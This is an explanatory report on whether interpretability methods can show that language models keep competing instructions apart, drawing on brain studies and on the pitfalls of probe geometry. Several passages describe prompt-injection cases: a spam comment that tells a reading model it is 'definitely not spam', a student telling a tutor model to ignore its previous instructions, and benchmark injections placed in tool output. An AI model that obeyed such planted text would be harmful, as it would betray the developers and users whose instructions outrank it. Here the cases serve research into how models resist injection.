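# Whether interpretability can show that language models keep competing instructions apart

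## What it means for a model to keep two instructions apart

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that an AI model computes between its input and its output, hoping to explain why the model behaves as it does. One open question concerns prompts that contain more than one instruction. For example, a company might build an application on a language model and write a system prompt, which is standing text for the model. The system prompt includes an instruction to answer in JSON, a rigid data format that other software can parse. A user then asks which planets have rings and requests the answer in plain prose. One answer can hardly satisfy both instructions. The company's software will fail on a paragraph of prose, and by the usual rules the model should answer in JSON.

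*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of mutually exclusive instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in prose. Given either instruction alone, every model complied at least 94% of the time. When the two conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to 96% in another model. So the models can follow either instruction, and something inside them determines which one they follow when the two conflict.

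The output does not show what happened to the losing instruction. Llama may have lost track of the JSON instruction's origin in the system prompt, or it may have kept the instruction intact to the end and given it too little weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) raise the same problem for behavioural studies in general in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, since an unchanged answer could come from a model that mistakes who is speaking or from one that identifies the speaker correctly but ignores the ranking. Telling these cases apart requires looking inside the model. Neuroscientists have reported that brains carry relevant and irrelevant task information along orthogonal directions (at right angles), and a model might represent the two instructions in a prompt the same way.

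### Tokens, layers and roles

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a prompt of 200 tokens produces 6,400 activations, any of which might contain information about an instruction. Each layer adds to the activation it receives rather than overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

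Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers exchange information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, a layer computes weights for that token and every earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. The layer then computes a vector from each of those tokens, multiplies each vector by its token's weight, and adds the sum to the current token's residual stream. It does this many times in parallel with different sets of weights. Another step in each layer processes each token's activation separately.

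Attention runs only backwards, so the activations at the system prompt's tokens cannot reflect a clash between JSON and prose that arises from a later user message. The clash can first appear at the user's tokens. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt, so everything that affects that word must be combined there. Balp-Straffon and colleagues took their readings at that token. But each further token of the answer can again attend to every earlier token, including those in the system prompt. A transformer can therefore return to an instruction when needed, and it never has to hold both instructions in one vector.

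The division of the prompt into parts also reaches the model as tokens. Ye and colleagues describe the input as one continuous stream, with tags marking where each role begins. The usual roles are system, user, assistant (the model's own replies) and tool (the output of programs, such as a fetched web page). Reasoning models have an additional role for their own reasoning. In a standard transformer, a tag is ordinary input, and nothing else marks the word "prose" as the user's. Either attention carries that information from the tag to the word, or the model infers it from how the text reads.

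### Which instruction should govern

Companies that train models rank the roles by authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has six levels. Root rules, which OpenAI sets and no message can override, rank highest. They are followed by system messages from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application, user messages, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. The lowest level covers tool output, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text, which have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some.

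Researchers mostly work with a shorter list. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the common version as system, user, tool, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) adds the conversation history between user and tool. Researchers also use "system" differently from OpenAI. The company's JSON instruction would be a developer message in OpenAI's scheme, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues put it in the system prompt. This report follows the researchers' usage from here on.

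OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

This order is a norm, and models fall short of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) conceded that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company said so again in October. OpenAI also calls the Spec an interface and not an implementation, meaning that it specifies the behaviour the company wants but not how a model produces it, so it does not require any particular arrangement of activations.

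A model does not always follow the relevant instruction, meaning the one that should govern its answer. Llama-3.1-8B followed the relevant instruction in only one conflict trial in ten, so an experimenter who compares the instructions it followed with those it did not follow is mostly comparing irrelevant instructions with relevant ones.

### How instructions come to compete

The instructions to answer in JSON and in prose conflict directly, and they come from different authorities. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) sets the target that a model should reject the conflicting parts of a user's message and still help with the rest, so the user should get an answer about planets, in JSON. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants an algebra tutor to give only hints, but a student demands the full solution and tells the model to ignore its previous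 instructions. The approved reply starts working through the problem with the student, one step at a time. When two messages in the same role contradict each other, the later one takes precedence.

The unit to keep apart is therefore smaller than a message. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy* defines an instruction as the smallest unit of natural-language command that influences the model's behaviour, and one user message may contain several, some of them valid. If a classifier can distinguish system tokens from user tokens, it has found a difference between sources, but this does not show whether the model also distinguishes the request for prose from the question about planets.

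A different sort of competition arises when an instruction is present but does not apply. Suppose the same system prompt also tells the model to send anyone who asks about refunds to a certain form. This instruction should have no effect on the answer to the question about planets, even though it outranks the user and contradicts nothing. The model must still retain it, because the next question may be about refunds. It is not always clear whether an instruction is irrelevant only for now or no longer in force. OpenAI counts an instruction as superseded when a later message at the same level makes it irrelevant, for instance by changing the subject, but wants the model to assume, when in doubt, that the earlier context still matters.

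Instructions can also appear inside material that the model is supposed to process. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model to say yes or no to whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a line telling any language model reading it that it is "definitely not spam". The right answer is yes. Erasing that line would discard useful evidence, because a comment that tries to influence the classifier is more likely to be spam. The model needs to use the line's content without obeying it, so a researcher who finds the quoted instruction fully readable in the activations has not found evidence of failure.

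Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants such text to take control of a model. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a set of conflict tests, treats it separately from conflicts between system and user. In its prompt injection tests, the user's request is harmless and the competing instruction is in a tool's output. Some versions simply append the instruction at the end, while others put it after a sentence that acknowledges the legitimate content.

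Whether a text is an instruction depends on more than its wording. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* describes an email that reaches the model through a tool while the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. Depending on the context, the same email is either plain data or an implied order to share those details. Parts of a single quotation can also differ in authority. OpenAI imagines a shop whose developer pastes in a customer's stated preferences and asks the model to follow them only on style. The customer wants every reply to end with a thank-you and wants any shipping discount he asks for. The model should say thank you but refuse the discount.

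These kinds of competition require different things of a model. It could resolve the conflict between JSON and prose by choosing one instruction and discarding the other. But it has to keep the refund instruction available, and it has to understand the spam comment fully without following the command in it. Evidence that a model separates instructions in one of these situations is therefore weak evidence that it does so in the others.

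### Forms that separation could take

The simplest possibility is that the model keeps the two instructions apart by their position in the prompt. Activations at the system prompt's tokens would carry the JSON instruction, and those at the user's tokens would carry the prose instruction. Attention would then select one instruction by giving its tokens high weights and the other's weights near zero. Reasoning models can also write in their reasoning which instruction applies, which creates new tokens to attend to. With this kind of separation, the two instructions may never be represented in the same activation, in which case the angle between them at the last token would be the wrong thing to measure.

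Attention may instead bring both instructions into the same activation, where they lie along different directions. A direction is a line in the space of possible activations along which some piece of information varies. The model may also suppress the instruction it doesn't follow, weakening it so that little remains by the time the answer begins. These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. If attention passes on only the JSON instruction, a researcher who looks only at the last token will see a weak prose signal and may report suppression, even though the prose instruction is still intact a few tokens earlier.

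The model may also have merged the two instructions into one quantity by the last token, something like how strongly to favor JSON, and discarded the rest. The instructions would then no longer be separate there, although a single number can still determine the format of an answer.

An example with an activation of only two numbers shows why right angles matter. Suppose a later part of the model measures the strength of the relevant instruction with the readout (1, 0), which means it multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0, then adds the results. The relevant instruction contributes the signal (2, 0), so the reading is 2. Now suppose an irrelevant instruction adds its own signal.

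- If that signal is (0, 3), at right angles to the readout, the activation becomes (2, 3) and the reading is still 2. The irrelevant signal is longer than the relevant one and does no harm.
- If a signal of the same length lies at 60 degrees to the readout, it is roughly (1.5, 2.6). The activation becomes (3.5, 2.6) and the reading rises to 3.5.

The error equals the length of the irrelevant signal times the cosine of its angle to the readout, here 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. At 120 degrees the cosine is −0.5 and the reading drops to 0.5, because the irrelevant instruction cancels most of the relevant one. In the 60-degree case, suppressing the irrelevant signal to a third of its length would help by lowering the reading to 2.5. Making that signal orthogonal to the readout works better because it removes the whole error and keeps the irrelevant information at full strength, which would suit a refund instruction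 that may be needed in a minute.

A readout at right angles to the irrelevant signal keeps that signal out of the reading, even if the two signals are not at right angles to each other. With the irrelevant signal still at (1.5, 2.6), a model could use the readout (0.87, −0.5) instead. The irrelevant signal would then contribute almost nothing, and the relevant one would still give about 1.7, a modest loss. Finding that two instructions lie at 60 degrees would therefore not show that they interfere.

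The other qualification is that orthogonal directions do not guarantee independence in a transformer, because its layers rescale each activation to a standard length before using it. A strong irrelevant signal can therefore weaken the reading of the relevant one. For example, when rescaled to length 1, the activation (2, 0) gives a reading of 1 along the first axis, whereas (2, 3) gives only 0.55. The effect should be much smaller in an activation of thousands of numbers, where two instructions account for a small part of the total length.

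### Three claims and who can test them

"The model keeps the instructions apart" can mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

The weakest sense is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can identify which instruction is present, or which is in force, better than a suitable baseline. A model can meet this standard with hardly any separation. If instructions to write JSON and prose pushed activations opposite ways along the same line, a probe could identify the one in force every time, but the model would be using one direction where the hypothesis requires two.

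A stronger claim is that the instructions lie along distinct directions, ideally orthogonal ones. Supporting it requires estimating a direction for each instruction and comparing them, and both steps can go wrong. Even a sound result would describe only how the model's activations are arranged. Later layers might use only one of the directions, or neither, because a researcher can fit a readout that the model doesn't apply.

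The strongest claim is that the two instructions are causally independent, meaning that altering the representation of one changes that instruction's effect on the answer but not the other's. Only an intervention can establish this. Directly conflicting instructions are hard to test this way. An answer in JSON can't also be in prose, so any change that produces more of one must produce less of the other, regardless of the geometry of the model's representations. Two instructions that could both show up in the answer, such as a format and a language, would make a cleaner test.

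All of this requires access to activations. Anyone can download an open-weight model, record every activation while it runs, and change them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, and also recorded activations in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Outsiders can only send text to a closed model and read its replies, and OpenAI may withhold even the written working of its reasoning models, or release only a summary. Ye and colleagues tested the behaviour of OpenAI's closed GPT-5 models from the outside, but used the open-weight gpt-oss-20b for their detailed case study of how a model represents roles.

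Only the developers of closed models in commercial use can therefore test any of the three claims on those models. Outsiders have to extrapolate from open models, and they have reason to be cautious, since eight open models followed the system prompt at rates ranging from 10% to 96%.

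## What brain recordings and small trained networks found

The idea that a relevant and an irrelevant instruction might lie at right angles comes from experiments on a simpler problem. A person or a monkey sees an image with two features, such as colour and motion, and must judge one while ignoring the other, which often points to a different answer. Later the rule switches, and the subject must judge the other feature instead.

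Neuroscientists can describe the activity of a group of neurons as a list of numbers, one firing rate per neuron, much as interpretability researchers describe an activation. They can therefore also look for directions along which a feature varies. When monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, both features reached the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps control behaviour. Recordings showed no sign that the brain had filtered out the irrelevant feature on the way. The relevant feature could still be selected because the signals for the two features and for the coming choice were separable within that region. A brain may therefore be able to ignore information without silencing it, by keeping it along a direction that has no effect on the decision.

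It was less clear whether brains arrange their activity this way. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) set out two rival theories in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*. According to one, the brain mixes stimuli and context into a code with very many dimensions, from which a simple readout can extract almost any combination of features. This code is flexible but has little structure, and it doesn't favour the current task. According to the other, training shapes a code with few dimensions around the tasks at hand, which weakens irrelevant features so that the tasks interfere less.

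### Lazy and rich learning

Flesch and colleagues first produced both kinds of code in small artificial networks. Each network had to classify images of a blurry blob by the blob's horizontal position in one task and by its vertical position in the other. An extra input indicated the current task. The networks had a single hidden layer, and the researchers mainly varied the size of the random weights before training.

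Networks with large initial weights learned in the "lazy" regime, in which the hidden layer stayed close to its random starting point and most of the learning took place in the weights connecting it to the output. Networks with small initial weights learned in the "rich" regime, in which training reorganised the hidden layer around the two tasks. Lazy learning was up to ten times faster, but rich networks performed better when images were noisy or when the researchers removed dimensions from the hidden activity. In the rich networks, six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in that activity, and three were enough for full performance. The lazy networks needed nine dimensions to account for the same share of variation and eight for full performance.

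The researchers then compared the hidden activity with three idealised geometries. Suppose a blob lies 2 units across and 3 units up, and a third number marks the task, 0 for horizontal and 1 for vertical.

- In the grid geometry, the network represents the blob as (2, 3, 0) in the horizontal task and (2, 3, 1) in the vertical task. Both features keep their full strength all the time.
- In the orthogonal geometry, it represents the blob as (2, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 1). Each task keeps only its relevant feature, and the two relevant features lie along different axes.
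- In the parallel geometry, it represents the blob as (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Both tasks use the same axis, which reflects how strongly the image favours one answer, whichever feature that preference came from.

The grid fitted the lazy networks best and the orthogonal geometry fitted the rich ones best. The parallel geometry did worse than either.

The name "orthogonal" can mislead, because the two features are also at right angles in the grid. The orthogonal geometry differs from the grid because each task suppresses the feature it doesn't need. It differs from the parallel geometry because features that are relevant at different times are at right angles. For instructions, this would be the angle between "answer in JSON" in a prompt where that instruction is in force and "answer in prose" in a prompt where that one is. Finding that this angle is 90 degrees would not show how the two instructions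 are arranged when they occur in the same prompt.

The rich networks produced this geometry through a form of gating. Their hidden units output zero whenever their total input is negative. For example, a unit might receive 0.4 from the blob's horizontal position, plus 1 in the horizontal task or minus 1 in the vertical task. Its total input would be 1.4 in the horizontal task, where it outputs 1.4, and −0.6 in the vertical task, where it outputs 0. The unit therefore carries horizontal position only when that position matters. If other units have the opposite arrangement, each task has its own group of units, and the two groups are orthogonal because they share no units. Up to about 60% of the rich networks' hidden units responded in only one task.

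Because these were artificial networks, Flesch and colleagues could switch units off. Silencing the units that responded in both tasks did not hurt performance. Silencing the task-specific units lowered accuracy to about 70%, the level expected if the network applied one compromise rule to both tasks. Silencing the units for one task impaired only that task. This comes close to demonstrating causal independence, the strongest of the three senses in which a system can keep two instructions apart, although only one task applied at a time. In the lazy networks, which also solved both tasks, it made no substantial difference which group the researchers silenced.

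### The same problem in people and monkeys

In the human version, 32 volunteers looked at pictures of trees and decided whether to plant each one. The colour of a frame around the picture signalled the context. Whether planting earned a reward or a penalty depended on the density of the branches in one context and the density of the leaves in the other. The volunteers had to learn this from the outcomes. Their accuracy rose from 64% at the start to 88% in the final session, during which Flesch and colleagues scanned their brains with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

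The researchers used representational similarity analysis, which measures how similarly each brain region responded to different trees and compares the pattern with the one each geometry predicts. The numbers below are t statistics, meaning the average fit across participants divided by its standard error. Values above roughly 2.6 pass the corrected threshold that Flesch and colleagues used.

| Region | Grid | Orthogonal | Parallel | Branch density only |
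|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 3.46 | 1.76 | −0.75 | 4.74 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.60 | 8.18 | −1.31 | 0.19 |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 1.31 | 7.77 | −1.41 | −0.35 |
| Mid-cingulate cortex | 1.08 | 7.17 | −1.88 | −0.50 |

Early visual cortex responded mainly to the branches in both contexts. The prefrontal, parietal and cingulate regions, which come later in the processing from eye to decision, fitted only the orthogonal geometry.

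It is less certain how thoroughly these regions suppressed the irrelevant feature. Flesch and colleagues trained a classifier to tell high from low density of a feature when it was relevant, then tested it on the same feature when it was irrelevant. The classifier still worked in early visual cortex, but its results in the other three regions were not significant at the corrected threshold of 0.0125. The p-value in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was 0.0275, which is poor evidence that the feature had disappeared. The classifier could also have failed because the feature was still represented at full strength but along a different direction. A separate analysis supports suppression better. It estimated how much each task compressed its irrelevant feature and found clear compression in all three regions. Flesch and colleagues conclude that the volunteers did not filter out irrelevant information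 completely.

Volunteers whose brain activity fitted the orthogonal model more closely also separated good trees from bad ones more cleanly, with less influence from the irrelevant feature. The rank correlation was 0.38 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 0.36 in mid-cingulate cortex and 0.27 in posterior parietal cortex. These are moderate correlations in a small group, and they cannot show whether the geometry caused the better judgements.

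An MRI scan averages over many neurons, so Flesch and colleagues also reanalysed recordings of single neurons from the two monkeys that had judged colour or motion. The orthogonal geometry best fitted the recordings from monkey A, but a model of colour alone best fitted those from monkey F, whose neurons hardly responded to motion even when it was the relevant feature. The single-neuron evidence for the orthogonal geometry therefore comes mainly from one animal.

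Timing seems to explain much of the apparent conflict between the reanalysis and the earlier finding that irrelevant information reaches the prefrontal cortex unfiltered. Flesch and colleagues concentrated on activity 300 to 600 milliseconds after the image appeared. When they divided the trial into shorter windows, they found a more grid-like pattern at first, with both features present, and a strongly task-specific one later. Whether a researcher reported that the brain retains or suppresses irrelevant information would therefore depend on which window they sampled.

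### Does the angle matter more than suppression?

In the tree experiment, suppression and right angles occurred together, so the data could not show which of them protects a decision. Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, using a game in which players see several arrow-shaped birds and must report which way the central bird, the target, is facing. The surrounding birds, or flankers, face either the same way as the target or a different way. People are slower and make more mistakes when the flankers face a different way, and psychologists use the size of this effect to measure how well someone ignores irrelevant information.

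This game resembles a conflict between instructions more closely than the tree task does. The target and flankers both indicate a direction at the same time, but only the target should determine the answer.

Jaffe and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 75 practised players. In each model, a seven-layer image-processing network computed from the picture how fast evidence should build up for each of the four possible directions. A second component turned those rates into a choice and a response time. The researchers adjusted both parts until the model reproduced the player's behaviour, including mistakes. Across players, the drop in accuracy that disagreeing flankers caused in the model correlated at 0.92 with the drop they caused in the player.

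The researchers first expected suppression to explain these differences, with models that retained more information about the flankers making more mistakes because of them. They measured the retained information by how well a classifier could read the flankers' direction from a whole layer and by how much the activity of single units revealed about it. Neither measure predicted how much the flankers slowed the model, and neither predicted how much they reduced its accuracy, with one exception in the third layer.

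Measuring the angle worked better. For each layer, Jaffe and colleagues identified one subspace that carries the target's direction and another that carries the flankers' direction. They then computed the average cosine of the angles between the two, which is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. In the third layer the subspaces were closely aligned, as though the network represented every bird's direction in the same way. They became more orthogonal in later layers. From the fourth layer on, models in which the two remained more aligned lost more accuracy to the flankers. Alignment did not predict how much the flankers slowed the responses, so at best it explains only the loss of accuracy.

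The null result for suppression is weaker evidence than it looks. A classifier that decodes the flankers' direction almost perfectly will still do so if that signal shrinks to a third of its size, provided that little else varies along the same direction. Classifier accuracy can therefore miss weakening that would reduce interference. The positive result is also limited, because it is a correlation across 75 models, and nobody rotated the flanker subspace in a model to see whether its mistakes changed. Jaffe and colleagues also measured angles in networks that imitate people, not in the people themselves, and the imitation was imperfect. On trials with disagreeing flankers, players tended to be less accurate when they answered fast, whereas the models tended to be more accurate.

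Another comparison makes the role of the angle more plausible. Jaffe and colleagues trained 75 new networks, with the same design and images, to give the correct answer instead of the player's answer. Flankers did not reduce these networks' accuracy, and from the third layer on, their target and flanker subspaces were more orthogonal than those in the networks that imitated players.

### When the rule itself is uncertain

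In the tree task the frame always indicated the rule, and in the flanker game the rule never changed. A language model, however, often has to work out from the prompt which instruction has authority. A team led by Cheng Xue and Marlene Cohen studied a similar kind of uncertainty and published the results in *Nature Neuroscience* in September 2026. According to Hunterton's news account of the study, *Your brain doesn't run out of room* (2026), more than 200 people and two rhesus monkeys took part.

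In the experiment described in the preprint *Feature interference as a neuronal basis for the behavioural cost*, monkeys saw two striped patches in succession and had to judge how either the fineness of the stripes or the position of the patch had changed. No cue told them which feature to judge, and the rule occasionally switched without warning, so they had to infer it from whether their recent answers had earned a reward. The preprint reports that people and monkeys judged the images less accurately when they were unsure of the rule. An artificial network that the team trained on the same tasks showed no such loss.

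To find out why, the team compared this network with another trained to reproduce the participants' choices, errors included. Both were recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry their activity forward. Xue, Markman and colleagues (2023) report in *Task interference underlies the task switch cost in perceptual decision-making*, a conference abstract on an earlier stage of the work, that the subspaces for the two tasks stayed separate in the network trained for correct choices but collapsed together in the one trained on a monkey's choices. This collapse made the tasks interfere with each other, especially when the rule was uncertain.

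The team then looked for the same pattern in the monkeys' brains and found that, under uncertainty, the irrelevant feature had a stronger representation and the representations of the two features became entangled. These changes compound because the error depends on both the length of the irrelevant signal and its angle to the readout. Suppose uncertainty doubles the signal's length from 1 to 2 and narrows its angle from 80 to 60 degrees. The extra length alone would raise the error from 0.17 to 0.35, and the narrower angle alone would raise it to 0.5. Together they would raise it to 1.0, nearly six times the original.

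The study also includes an intervention, which the tree experiment and the flanker models lack. On half the trials, the researchers passed a small electrical current into the monkeys' visual cortex. Hunterton reports that the resulting interference was greatest when the animals were most uncertain, as the team had predicted. This makes it harder to dismiss the entanglement as a by-product of poor performance. But a current adds activity to whatever neurons it reaches and cannot set the angle between two representations. Only two animals received it. Signal strength and entanglement also changed together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the errors.

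Brains may not aim for complete separation. Huang et al. (2026), in *Adaptive behavior is guided by integrated representations of controlled and non-controlled information*, found that the brain encodes information selected by cognitive control and information outside that control in partly overlapping subspaces. The strengths of both representations jointly predicted performance. Some overlap may be useful when the two sources of information usually agree, as flankers and target often do, because each then supports the other.

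### What a language model should show if it works the same way

If these findings carry over to other systems, they predict which errors a system will make when it fails to ignore something, as well as a right angle between relevant and irrelevant information. When the birds faced different directions, the flanker models' wrong answers nearly always matched the direction of the flankers. Likewise, a language model that fails to separate the two format instructions should tend to produce prose, or a mixture of prose and JSON, and rarely some third format. These errors should be more common in prompts where the model represents the two instructions in more closely aligned directions. Making the prompt vague about which instruction has authority should strengthen the model's representation of the irrelevant instruction and bring it closer to that of the relevant one.

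In the monkey recordings, both features were present early in the trial, and the irrelevant one weakened only later. In the flanker models, the target and flankers shared a representation of direction in the third layer, and their representations became more orthogonal in later layers. High cosine similarity between the representations of competing instructions in a language model's early layers would therefore be unsurprising, and it would be weak evidence about whether the instructions interfere by the time the model answers.

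Even if researchers don't find the orthogonal geometry in a model, the model may still keep its tasks apart. Lazy networks solved both tasks while representing every feature at full strength. They were more fragile than networks with the orthogonal geometry, so the two kinds might perform differently only under noise or damage.

The main reason these predictions may not carry over to language models is that researchers trained every network on the task itself. The rich networks had two fixed tasks and could dedicate units to each. The flanker models each learned from a player who had completed at least 25,000 trials. A language model may get an instruction about a refund form that never appeared in its training, and its weights do not change as it processes the prompt. It may have developed something like dedicated units for common requests such as JSON, but any separation of an unfamiliar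 instruction has to rely on mechanisms it learned for other purposes.

Flesch and colleagues' volunteers had to discover the relevant features by trial and error and practised extensively before the scan. The researchers suggest that people who knew the relevant features in advance and practised less might show the lazy pattern instead, but they leave that experiment to future work. A language model given its instructions in a prompt is in much the same position as those untested people.

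## How separation is measured, and what can mimic it

To look for this arrangement in a language model, a researcher records activations from prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the system prompt asks for JSON or prose. The average difference between the two groups of activations gives a direction for that piece of information. The researcher uses another set of prompts to find a direction for the competing instruction, and measures the angle between the two directions. Choices in this procedure can produce a right angle even when the model doesn't keep the instructions apart, or hide a right angle that exists.

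### Choosing prompts, tokens and layers

Contrasting prompts should differ only in the thing under study. If the system always asks for JSON and the user always asks for prose, the two instructions also differ in role and position. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore ran each of their 41 instruction pairs twice, swapping which instruction came from the system and which from the user. They combined every pair with 50 tasks and with five styles of phrasing for each role. Including comparison conditions, this came to 114,800 prompts per model.

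The next choice is which token's activations to read. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacements pushed the model towards calling the statement true in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark looked for truth in the second group, because the first probably encoded the city and the third already encoded the answer. The same method could distinguish activations that carry an instruction's text from those that carry the model's choice of format.

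*PRISM* (2026) recovers a list of instructions from a model's activations, using only activations recorded while the model writes its answer. An instruction recovered this way was still represented after the prompt ended, but the model may not have been following it.

The angle also depends on the layer, as it did in the flanker models. If a researcher measures it in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and reports the value closest to 90 degrees, that value may be close to 90 by chance. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring the angle on another avoids this problem.

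### Estimating a direction

Suppose the researcher has activations for two classes of prompt, with averages μ₊ and μ₋. There are three common ways to turn these activations into a direction.

- The difference in means is δ = μ₊ − μ₋.
- The mass-mean direction, in its covariance-corrected form, is w = Σ⁻¹δ. Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each number in the activation varies among prompts of the same class and how pairs of numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on numbers that vary a lot for other reasons.
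- Logistic regression models the probability of the positive class as 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is an activation. It chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on the length of w.

The standard way to compare two directions u and v is their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|). Here u·v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| is the length of u.

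These methods can give very different directions for the same signal. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers that vary independently within each class, with variances of 100 and 1. If the difference in means between the classes is (1, 0.1), the mass-mean method divides each entry by its variance and gives (0.01, 0.1). The cosine between the two directions is 0.02 / (1.005 × 0.1005), or about 0.20, an angle of 79 degrees. Someone who took these for the directions of two instructions would call them nearly orthogonal, even though both are directions for the same signal.

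The difference in means and the mass-mean direction are both legitimate probes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses a textbook formula for a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If the readings in each class follow a bell curve, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw) is the probe's signal-to-noise ratio and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, the signal is so weak that both probes have an AUROC just above 0.5. Making the class difference 20 times as long leaves every angle unchanged but raises the AUROC to 0.92 for the difference in means and 0.98 for the mass-mean direction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found probes for one signal pointing in different directions in real activations, with average cosines between 0.02 and 0.30 among three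 probes.

The probes diverge because the methods estimate different things. The difference in means describes how activations move when the instruction changes. The other two methods are optimized to detect that movement amid everything else that varies. Marks and Tegmark show that logistic regression can tilt away from a feature's true direction to avoid interference from an overlapping feature.

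Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the direction representing a feature can differ greatly from the direction of the probe that reads it. A small version of their construction uses four-dimensional vectors. Suppose the JSON instruction adds (1, 0, 3, 0) to the activation and the prose instruction adds (0, 1, 3, 0). These additions have a cosine of 0.9, so they point in nearly the same direction. The probe (1, 0, 0, 3) still gives a reading of 1 for the JSON instruction and 0 for the prose one, and (0, 1, 0, 3) does the reverse. The probes also have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, but each has a cosine of only 0.1 with the instruction it reads. Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements cannot occur when all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

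Interference depends on the angle between one instruction's probe and the other's representation, as in the earlier example of signals at 60 degrees. A study that reports only the angle between two probes, or only the angle between two differences in means, does not show how much the instructions interfere.

### Right angles are the default

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. We can show this for an activation of d numbers by setting each entry of two directions to plus or minus 1/√d with a separate coin toss. Each direction has length 1, so their cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each product is plus or minus 1/d, with mean 0 and variance 1/d². The d products are independent, so the cosine has mean 0, variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

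For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Roughly 95% of random pairs have an angle between 88 and 92 degrees. By a bound that Garg and colleagues use, fewer than three pairs in a billion have a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1. A cosine of 0.02 between the directions for two instructions is therefore typical of random directions, and it can't show that training taught the model to hold the instructions apart.

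Coin tosses may also be the wrong comparison, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations of 8,192 numbers while a model processed true and false statements, and estimated that the data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions. If random directions fall mostly within 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosine is about 0.1. A cosine of 0.1 would then be only one standard deviation from chance, compared with over six by the simple formula for 4,096 numbers. A researcher can get a fairer chance level from the data by shuffling the labels, computing the difference in means between the now meaningless classes, repeating this many times and measuring the cosines among the results.

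Estimation noise also pushes the angles between estimated directions towards 90 degrees. Suppose the true difference in means has length 1 and the variances of the activation's components add up to 100. With n prompts in each class, noise adds a random vector to the estimate, with an average squared length of 2 × 100/n. At 50 prompts per class that average is 4, and the expected cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction is about 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. At 5,000 prompts per class, the expected cosine rises to 0.96.

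Split-half reliability shows how serious this is. The researcher divides the prompts at random, estimates the same direction from each half and computes the cosine between the two estimates. If that cosine is only 0.2 for each of two instructions, a cosine of 0.15 between the instructions' directions is not evidence of separation. Dividing 0.15 by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities, which is 0.2 here, gives an estimated true cosine of 0.75.

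Noise can produce the opposite error, making unrelated directions look similar, when two estimates share data. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average activation on the same neutral prompts from the averages on the JSON prompts and on the prose prompts. Even if all three averages differ only by noise, the expected cosine between the two differences is about 0.5, because both contain the same subtracted vector. Comparing raw activations, without subtracting anything, inflates the cosine even more. If all activations share an average of length 10, and two instructions each add a component of length 1 perpendicular to that average and to each other, the raw cosine is 0.99.

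Representing an instruction may also take more than one direction, in which case researchers usually compare subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between two directions that are perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspaces. If the columns of U and the columns of V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

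The overlap expected by chance between two subspaces rises with their size, because more pairs of directions could align. For two random eight-dimensional subspaces in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically around 0.08. If the data occupy only 100 of those dimensions, the largest cosine rises to around 0.5. Comparing average principal angles across two studies therefore requires knowing these dimensions for both.

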